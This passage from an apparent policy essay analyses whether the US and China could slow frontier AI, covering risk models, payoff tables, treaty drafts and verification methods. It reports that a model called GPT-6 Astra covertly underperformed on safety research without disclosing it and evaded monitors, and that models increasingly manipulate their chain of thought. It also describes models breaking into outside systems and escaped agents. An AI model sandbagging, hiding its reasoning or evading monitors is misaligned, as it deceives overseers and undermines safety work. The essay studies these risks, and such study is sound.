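The equation also assumes that safety knowledge is permanent, so that what researchers learn from one model keeps protecting them from stronger ones. Pachocki's account of monitoring gives a reason to doubt this. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers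 do have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. If safety methods become less effective as models improve, a pause may produce less lasting safety than Gan's figures suggest. Continuing at full speed would also be riskier, since researchers would have to replace their tools more often.

### Whether AI can speed up safety research too

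The case for slowing down to give safety research more time would be much weaker if AI could do that research as fast as it does capability research. The best evidence that it could do so comes from problems with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety question of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

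*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers a wider set of problems. Automated researchers devised training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, without making the models much less capable. The best methods worked on all ten. They also held up on a test the automated researchers had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting from experienced human researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

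This helps with any failure that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests, which gave the AI researchers a clear target, as a coding problem does. Failures that nobody has a test for are harder, such as a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do harm. Someone must first decide that such a failure is worth looking for and then judge which approach is likely to find it.

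Evidence on AI's ability to choose the next step in research is mixed. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and had models suggest an alternative. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for an older model in November 2025. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The models are useful for correcting a researcher's poor choices, but they are still some way from being able to direct the research.

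Models did worse on a direct test of judgement about safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, the model's score is only about two standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it. The rapid improvement METR finds in software tasks had not carried over to this test.

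A capable AI system may perform below its ability on safety research. Staff at OpenAI had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, so the company compared its performance on matched coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the tasks were framed as capabilities research and about 10 percent when they were framed as safety research. Astra did not disclose this underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

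OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research involves teaching a model to evade monitors, for example, and the company thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many such tasks openly. This motive may be less alarming than a wish to escape control, but it affects the argument from time in the same way. If automation helps capability research more than safety research, the gap between them widens, and here the model did about three-fifths as much on the safety side. OpenAI has not found the exact cause, though the model's shortfall on safety work grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model on 1 September.

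AI will probably speed up the parts of safety research whose results people can score, and may already do some of them better than experienced researchers. There is much weaker evidence that it can help choose what to study or recognise a failure nobody has seen before. To use AI for that work, people would have to trust systems whose trustworthiness they are still trying to establish. Slower frontier development would give them more time to check those systems.

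### The case against slowing down

Researchers often need advanced models to make progress on safety. Pachocki gives the example of chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only after developers had built models that reason in words. If they had paused a year earlier, they could not have spent that year improving it. In Gan's equation, the productivity of safety research can change with the models available, but the worked example holds it constant. If stronger models make safety research much more productive, an early pause would waste some of the time it provides.

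This argument is stronger on when to pause than on whether to pause. Developers already have models that have broken into outside systems and underperformed on safety tasks without disclosing it, and nobody fully understands why. OpenAI reported in August that it was keeping many of its workloads on hold and giving safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new, more secure systems. Its researchers had plenty to study without training a larger model.

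A more serious difficulty is that compute accumulates during a pause. Companies keep installing chips they have already ordered, and Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so developers would have four times as much after a year. Gan also assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so they would restart at twice the pace. Work that would have taken 18 months without a pause would then take about 11, and developers would finish only five months later than if they had not paused. After a 36-month pause, the same work would take less than four months.

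People would then have very little time to notice that something had gone wrong before the next model arrived. Gan's figures include this faster restart and still show a large fall in risk. But Gan calculates the danger of new training from how much capability developers add, not how quickly they add it. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual climb to the same level, the benefit of a pause is smaller. A pause might also reduce investment in chips, which would make the restart slower. Governments could limit the jump by restarting development gradually, but their agreement would then have to last well beyond the pause.

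Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that defenders will need them to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. This argument has force if other developers keep going. A mutual slowdown would weaken it, since attacking systems would also improve more slowly, but would not remove it, because criminals could still use the strong models that anyone can download. Pachocki also does not accept the need for defence as an excuse for racing ahead at all costs.

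A slowdown can also leave everyone less safe if only the careful developers take part, because the least cautious can then catch up. Anthropic makes this argument, and it applies to countries as well as companies.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would instead put the effort into societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. By this they mean the ability of institutions to withstand harm and recover from it. They accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it must end in superintelligence. They expect the effects of AI to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

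Resilience has a great advantage in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, because it requires neither to give up any AI capability. A country can repair its software, keep backups of its payment records and prepare to run a power grid by hand, whatever the other does. Hugging Face's own defences were enough to stop the July agents. If most of the danger came from accidents on that scale, the two governments might not need to slow the frontier. Resilience offers less protection against a system that can defeat the defences or spread faster than people can respond.

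Building resilience also takes time. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, faster than people could repair them. A more capable model would find more, whether defenders or attackers were using it. So even someone who cares most about resilience has a reason to want a slower frontier, at least until repairs catch up.

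## Why neither country slows down alone

A government can want frontier AI to advance more slowly and still refuse to slow down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual reason on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later he testified to a House committee, where Democrats and Republicans both raised worries about AI (Williams, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*, 2026). He said there that AI companies could "stop any time they want to" (Talk Radio 1190, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, 2026).

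Any company or country is free to stop, but it may not like the result if its rival carries on. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

The September remark combines a prediction that China would not pause with a judgement that the United States would lose too much by pausing alone. That judgement depends on how fast China would catch up.

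### How long a leader could stop

Bessent puts the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. That estimate suggests China would catch up if the US paused for that long, though Gan shows why it could take longer.

A follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, a process economists call diffusion. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as it gets closer and has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own research.

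Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts.

If the gap is 100 units, the follower at first gains 16.6 units a month, 13.2 by copying and 3.4 by its own research. A six-month lead means that the follower would close the gap in six months at that speed. But copying slows as the gap shrinks, so after six months the follower is still about 31 units behind and gaining only 7.5 a month. It catches up in month 12.

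The 12-month figure is partly an assumption. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much copying would make them consistent. Copying has to supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94 percent if it is four, and 58 percent if it is eight. Nobody has measured the real share. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months, and one that also had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

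Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies distil their models from closed American ones, as Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. If Chinese companies depend on this copying, they would slow down when there was nothing new to copy, and the United States could pause for longer than its lead suggests. Officials, however, usually mention distillation to show how urgent the race is.

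A leader can slow down for longer if it doesn't stop completely. In the 100-unit example, a leader that keeps advancing by at least 3.4 units a month, a fifth of its normal speed, stays ahead indefinitely, though its lead shrinks. At half speed, the lead settles at about 37 units, and the time the leader could later stop and still stay ahead falls from 12 months to just under seven.

China has no such room to slow down, since a follower has no lead to use up. Stopping would also do little to reduce the danger. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race and 75 percent when the leader develops at full speed with no rival, so a follower that shut down its programme completely would give up the race to lower the risk by only five percentage points.

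### When slowing down at home raises the total risk

Bessent's "can't" is too strong for the leading country, at least in Gan's scenario. If the United States alone paused for 12 months and used the time for safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80 percent to 29 percent, nearly as low as the 27 percent if both countries paused. But the pause would use up the whole American lead. If the first country to finish cannot protect both, the American pause would lower the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

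Other ways of slowing down alone do worse, and some increase the risk. Gan tested several policies for the leader while the follower races at full speed:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Shortest catch-up time along the way | Chance if the first to finish cannot protect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 0 | 94% |
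| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 1.5 months | 99% |
| Does its research with models several months old | 87% | 3.9 months | 97% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 4.5 months | 86% |
| Gives 25% of compute to safety, taken from customers | 57% | 9.9 months | 99% |

The risk ceiling slows the leader's development just enough to keep each month's danger under a limit. It lowers the chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65, but with a rival racing, it raises the total risk from 80 percent to 97. The ceiling has little effect early on, when systems are weak, and slows the leader most at the end, when they are strongest. The follower then catches up with less safety knowledge, and the two go through the most dangerous stage together. The follower's systems account for 13 percentage points of the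 total risk in an ordinary race and 47 under the ceiling.

A rule that makes researchers work with older models fails for the same reason. Steadier limits do better because they spread the delay over the whole period. The option in the last row of the table is the most interesting for a government that doesn't trust its rival, because it doesn't shorten the lead. The leader keeps using half its compute for capability research and moves a fifth of the total from customers to safety. Washington could order this without Beijing's agreement. But customers get 45 percent of compute in Gan's baseline, so the companies would lose nearly half of the compute they use to earn money.

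The ranking could change with different assumptions, but it suggests that a strict domestic rule won't necessarily help. The rule's effect depends on when it slows the leader and what the rival is doing at that time.

### The payoffs of pausing and racing

Gan sets out the choice between the two countries as a game. Each can pause or advance, and what it gets depends on what the other does. Five things determine the payoffs:

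- Y is the value a country puts on surviving, apart from any power over the other. In the example it is 1.
- Z is the extra value of strategic control, which is 4. If neither country gets ahead alone, each expects half.
- c is the cost of developing AI, 0.8.
- d is the cost of pausing, 0.2.
- The chance of catastrophe is p0 = 10 percent if neither country advances, p1 = 20 percent if one does, and p2 = 40 percent if both do.

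A catastrophe destroys everything a country values, so each payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by what the country would then have, minus what it spent. In the last column below, only p1 changes, from 20 percent to 36 percent.

| Outcome for one country | Formula | p1 = 20% | p1 = 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances while the other pauses | (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.64 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.4 |
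| Both pause | (1 − p0)(Y + Z/2) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | (1 − p2)(Y + Z/2) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | (1 − p1)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.64 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.44 |

In the 20 percent column, if the other country pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the other country advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better either way, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, though each would have had 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

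Bessent is right, in this example, that if China won't pause, the United States does better to race (1.0) than to pause (0.6). But he didn't mention the 3.2 that the United States would get by racing while China paused. If Beijing did pause, Washington would be tempted to continue and take all the gains for itself. Beijing can work this out too, so a Chinese offer to stop would not be enough to end the race. Each side would need some way of knowing that the other had really stopped, and time to react if it hadn't.

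### When a shared danger changes what countries do

If advancing alone is more dangerous than the two governments had thought, with a 36 percent chance of catastrophe, then leaving a mutual pause is worth 2.4 and staying in it is worth 2.5. Neither country wants to leave first, so the pause holds without any punishment. The incentive to leave first disappears once the chance of catastrophe reaches 34 percent.

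Both countries may still race, because a country whose rival is racing gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.44 by pausing. When advancing alone carries a 36 percent risk, a country does better to pause only if it is at least 85 percent sure that the other will pause too. If the risk of advancing alone were 40 percent, the same as in a race between both, it would still need to be about 67 percent sure.

Fear of the race itself has much less effect. If the chance of catastrophe when both countries race rises from 40 to 50 percent, and the danger of advancing alone stays at 20 percent, the race is worth 0.7 to each country. An agreement then becomes more valuable. But if its rival keeps the agreement, a country still gets 3.2 from breaking it and 2.5 from keeping it. If its rival races, it still gets 0.7 from racing too and 0.6 from pausing alone. Both governments would therefore keep racing, despite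 being more afraid.

If the danger from both countries racing rose above about 53 percent, a country would rather pause than race against a rival that was already racing. Even this wouldn't produce a mutual pause, because each government would want to convince the other that it would race no matter what, so that the other would pause.

A government's incentive to slow down depends on whose systems it fears. If Beijing expects an American system to run out of control but trusts its own, its payoff from pausing while the Americans advance falls, but the value of its own breakout stays at 3.2. Fear of the other side's AI therefore makes racing more attractive. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees the danger roughly this way, and many American officials seem to see Chinese AI similarly. A government will change course only if it thinks it could lose control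 of its own models, even while winning.

The example's conclusion depends heavily on some of its numbers. Replacing a mutual race with a mutual pause yields a gain of 1.5, and 0.6 of that is money saved on development. A government that regards AI as a source of growth and tax revenue may not count stopping as a saving. If pausing cost as much as developing, a mutual pause would be worth only 1.9. Breaking out would then be worth more than pausing, even if the danger of advancing alone were 40 percent.

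Whether a country races depends as much on the value of winning as on the danger. In this example, control is worth four times as much as survival without it, and Gan says that no evidence guides either value. If control were worth less than twice as much, a country would do better to pause whatever its rival did. The value of winning depends in turn on how much power the winner would get. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat the methods many people assume a superintelligence could use to disarm a nuclear state, such as finding its submarines and mobile missiles or building a perfect missile defence. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race would keep its nuclear weapons and its independence, so each country would have less reason to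 take risks to finish first.

### Winning first and using the lead for safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposed that the democracies instead deny those countries advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and use the extra lead to build powerful AI more carefully while still finishing first. In September he called for a worldwide slowdown but still supported the chip restrictions.

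This plan's main appeal is that it requires nothing of Beijing, and a bigger lead does allow a longer pause. Gan cuts the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as a rough stand-in for chip controls, and finds that the leader can pause for 13.5 months instead of 12. The chance of catastrophe after the longest possible pause falls from 29 percent to 24 percent. If the leader instead guards its methods well enough to halve their diffusion to the follower, it can pause for 15.2 months and the chance falls to 18 percent. So in this scenario, security in American laboratories helps about twice as much as chip controls. Chip controls lengthen the pause by about six weeks, and security lengthens it by about three months.

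American policy does not clearly favour security. Revell reports that Bessent's answer to Chinese distillation is for Americans to develop more open-source AI, which would help them compete for customers abroad. But Chinese laboratories could download those models too, and unless the models were well behind the frontier, releasing them would speed up the diffusion that Bessent complains about.

A lead also reduces the danger only if the country that holds it slows down to work on safety. It would have to do so late in the race, when victory looks closest and its rival is catching up fastest. Officials who had spent years arguing that the lead was vital would then have to give up most of it. They seem unlikely to do so without a rule adopted well in advance.

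The rival will react as well. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, responds to an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence while admitting that nobody knows how to control systems much smarter than people. Brakel objects that a race makes sense only if somebody can win it. Brakel also expects that China or Russia would attack first if they believed the Americans were about to gain a decisive military advantage. On that view, the plan becomes more dangerous as it gets closer to succeeding. Amodei's version is milder than Aschenbrenner's, because he wants the lead partly in order to go slower, but Chinese military leaders watching the gap widen would have trouble telling the two plans apart.

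### Deterring a breakout by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Because both sides know this, neither would get far with such a bid. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that something like it already exists.

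In the payoff table, sabotage lowers the value of advancing alone. Suppose a successful attack returns both countries to an ordinary race, worth 1.0. Advancing alone would then stop being worthwhile once the attack had about a 32 percent chance of success. That is a modest requirement for two countries with large intelligence services, and neither would need to trust the other.

A state considering an attack on a rival's AI programme would have trouble identifying what to attack. Missiles and bombers are easy to count, but AI is not, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often miss them. A state could suddenly pull ahead by improving its methods in data centres that look the same as they did a month earlier. Its rival might then strike too late, or strike a company doing nothing unusual.

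Sabotage also depends on each side interpreting the other's attacks correctly. A government whose largest training run suddenly failed would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a runaway agent or a foreign attack, and the July intrusion showed how long that can take. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise that sabotage could escalate, and suggest agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities. Both would help, but bombing a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would still be an act of war.

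A more basic limitation is that the threat of sabotage is aimed at a country that deliberately tries to dominate. Two countries could both stay just short of provoking an attack and still lose control of what they had built. The threat also gives each side a reason to improve the hacking skills that made the July agents dangerous. Sabotage is probably best thought of as a fallback for the two governments if an agreement failed, and its possibility might make an agreement easier to get.

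### Whether the race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. Its title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to reach artificial general intelligence first.

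People want to win the race because they think superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival facing permanent defeat might go to war to prevent it. A system powerful enough to overpower any state might also overpower its builders. If the builders did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could ignore their own country's courts and voters. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

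The 36 percent column of the payoff table could describe a country that, by advancing alone, has a 20 percent chance of losing control and a separate 20 percent chance of provoking a catastrophic war. The chance that it escapes both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which leaves a 36 percent chance of at least one. At that level of danger, breaking out is no longer worth the risk.

The argument is less persuasive to the people it most needs to convince. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of its systems, as believers in the dominance doctrine do, can agree that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and still deny that it would escape. If they also expect a finished superintelligence to deter any attack, they will discount the risk of war too, so they will still compare 3.2 with 2.5 and want to race. Katzke and Futerman have shown that it is inconsistent to believe in the power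 of superintelligence and ignore its dangers, but not how large those dangers are, and whether a pause is stable depends on their size.

Rendall and colleagues list three ways to lose an AI race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the technology. These dangers can worsen one another. A state that was falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so that a surprise attack could not disarm it. The Soviet Union partly did this with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could turn China into the rival that the sprint's supporters say it already is.

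The evidence on Chinese intentions is mixed. Brakel thought in 2024 that cautious voices were winning in Beijing, but named a science minister and the director of a state-backed AI programme among those pushing back against restraint. Qian has since described Chinese work on self-improving AI that Western observers tend to miss. In a trust dilemma, it is not enough for China to be undecided. At 85 percent, an American president would need to be nearly certain of Chinese restraint before pausing, and Xi would need the same certainty about American restraint. Trump's talk of winning is unlikely to have reassured anyone in Beijing.

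### The race among companies

American AI companies face a similar problem among themselves. Each would be safer if all of them slowed down, but would lose customers, staff and investors if it slowed down alone. Talk Radio 1190 quotes an Anthropic employee who resigned over this and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Bessent is right that the companies can stop any time they like, but a company that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors, as the United States would to China.

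Competition among American companies also makes it harder to use a national lead for safety. If the leading American company is eight months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, it can slow down for only those weeks before the rival catches up. It could use the rest of the national lead only if its American competitors slowed down too.

A government can restrain its own companies in a way it can't restrain a rival country, because it can bind them all to the same rule and punish those that cheat. In June, Washington made Anthropic withdraw a model from every customer. But a rule that slowed American companies too much would let China overtake them. Gan calculates that American companies acting together, with no foreign rival, would spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research and run a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. If they spent that little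 while China was racing, China would overtake them after about 13.6 months. Taking the rival into account, the best constant share is 2.5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is then 57 percent, with 33 of those points coming from the trailing country's systems.

Without a government rule, the companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down, and they would risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and it is not obvious that similar public statements by several executives amount to one. Even so, the lawsuit gives the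 companies' lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less about slowing down.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a November question from the US Chamber of Commerce. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that wanted to compare tests or warn one another about an escaped agent. An agreement to hold back stronger models is much closer to what the law forbids, so companies would probably need Congress or a regulator to order it.

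## How a mutual slowdown could be checked and how long it could last

If Washington and Beijing both wanted to slow down, each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping its word. Otherwise, either could secretly resume development to get ahead, a move known as a breakout. Two groups of researchers have drafted agreements detailed enough to show what verification would involve. One agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The other would let AI advance under joint supervision and delay superintelligence until 2040.

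### A treaty against large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of more than a dozen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it.

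An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first two members. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and each could veto the technical staff's actions. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The treaty's main limit would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can already download, took about three times as many operations. People could keep using such models but could not train them much further.

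Enforcing this requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the ceiling, so smaller clusters pose little threat. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. On their assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the ceiling in about 12 days. Doing so once would not be a catastrophe, because they set the ceiling below the level they consider dangerous. Still, the treaty could not rely on satellites alone, so it would also track every new chip from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, so there are few factories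 to watch.

The draft treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, and inspectors would interview researchers who used to do this work. Better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with a twenty-seventh of the compute, and a fixed limit on compute would do little to restrict what models can do. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative here.

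The draft is weakest when one of the two main parties comes under suspicion. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council calls for a surprise inspection. But the council acts by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The parties agree not to treat these as aggression, but a government might not keep to that agreement after its data centre was bombed.

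### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplies many of Gan's numbers, published *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In its story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready. In its proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI then develops under joint rules until it matches top human experts in 2035, and the two countries pause until 2040.

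In the plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country begins by declaring its compute, and the whole world stops training new models while continuing to run old ones. A long negotiation follows. The plan does not aim for a permanent pause because, according to the summary, one would almost certainly break down within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the countries were worse, and the longer it lasted, the more chance some government would have to build superintelligence in secret.

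The rules for chips resemble those in the draft treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either China or the United States stop them from working at any time. Each country could then respond quickly to cheating without getting the other's consent or bombing anything. Each could also shut down the other's AI industry during a crisis over Taiwan, and officials would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

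Plan A is vaguer than the draft treaty about who decides what is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan would expose dangerous training practices but leave countries to bargain over whether to allow them, with more influential countries having more say. The draft treaty specifies exactly who decides, but it requires two rivals to agree on everything, so they may decide very little.

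### What inspectors could check now

Frontier AI is easier to inspect than most software because training it takes thousands of specialised chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, and that the large installations this requires are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys possible verification methods and estimates how soon each could work. Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the two documents are not independent.

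| Method | How it works | Readiness | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras | Now, if the host lets them in | The size and layout of the site |
| Locating chips remotely | A chip shows roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in known places | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with | The chip's general location |
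| Repeating declared work | Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs in a data centre's log | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, unless that site keeps them secret |
| Slowing the connections | Slow links between groups of chips allow a model to answer users but make training inefficient | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Very little about the code |
| Add-on security processor | A sealed device beside each chip compares its work with what the owner declared | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting | Whether the work matches the declaration |
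| Sealed model tests | A protected part of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a state | The test result |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff report secret projects | Now | Whatever the staff know |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods need years of work, but that governments can often do without the unfinished technology if they are willing to grant more access. The methods closest to ready, counting and interviewing, are also the most intrusive.

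Slowing the connections between groups of chips is the most promising of the near-term methods. Engineers could link 128 chips closely but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still send text to users, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that thousands of chips share when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to guard the cables, but they would not have to read any code.

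However, this method and several others depend on separating training from the running of finished models, and that distinction is becoming less useful because a finished model running as an agent can do research on its successor. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to advance superintelligence much in this way, which made monitoring easier. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. If a pause stopped training but let thousands of agents keep designing better methods, both countries would be ready to advance quickly as soon as it ended. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

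The technology for verifying a slowdown is less advanced than the plans require. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a field that has pilot systems and aims, among other things, to prove that a given set of chips is only running models, not training them. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, although the plan calls for declarations and modifications covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre and hardware on which engineers could test the methods. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor a country's compute without its cooperation.

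### How much monitoring is enough

No inspection system would catch every violation, but Gan shows that it wouldn't have to. It has to catch enough violations that cheating isn't worth the risk, and cost little enough that both countries will pay for it.

In Gan's game, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers. If the other side discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0, the same as in a race. Compared with racing, cheating therefore gains 2.2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while keeping the agreement gains 1.5 for certain. A government does better to comply as long as a breakout has no more than a 68 percent chance of going undiscovered until too late, since 68 percent of 2.2 is about 1.5.

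How often a breakout succeeds depends on how hard inspectors look and on how long they have. The time a country has to detect a breakout and answer it before it becomes decisive is its response window, w. If monitoring would turn up a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, then:

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

The chance of finding a secret programme before it catches up has to be at least 32 percent. This requires m × w, the number of findings a month multiplied by the leader's window in months, to be at least 0.383. The window is the time a secret programme in the following country would need to catch up, which is 12 months at the start of a pause. Monitoring therefore has to produce about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to notice a secret programme, and the agreement would still hold.

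Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 units times m, the number of findings per month. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 units it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. That much monitoring is enough to deter a breakout if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed for deterrence would take more from each country than the agreement gives it.

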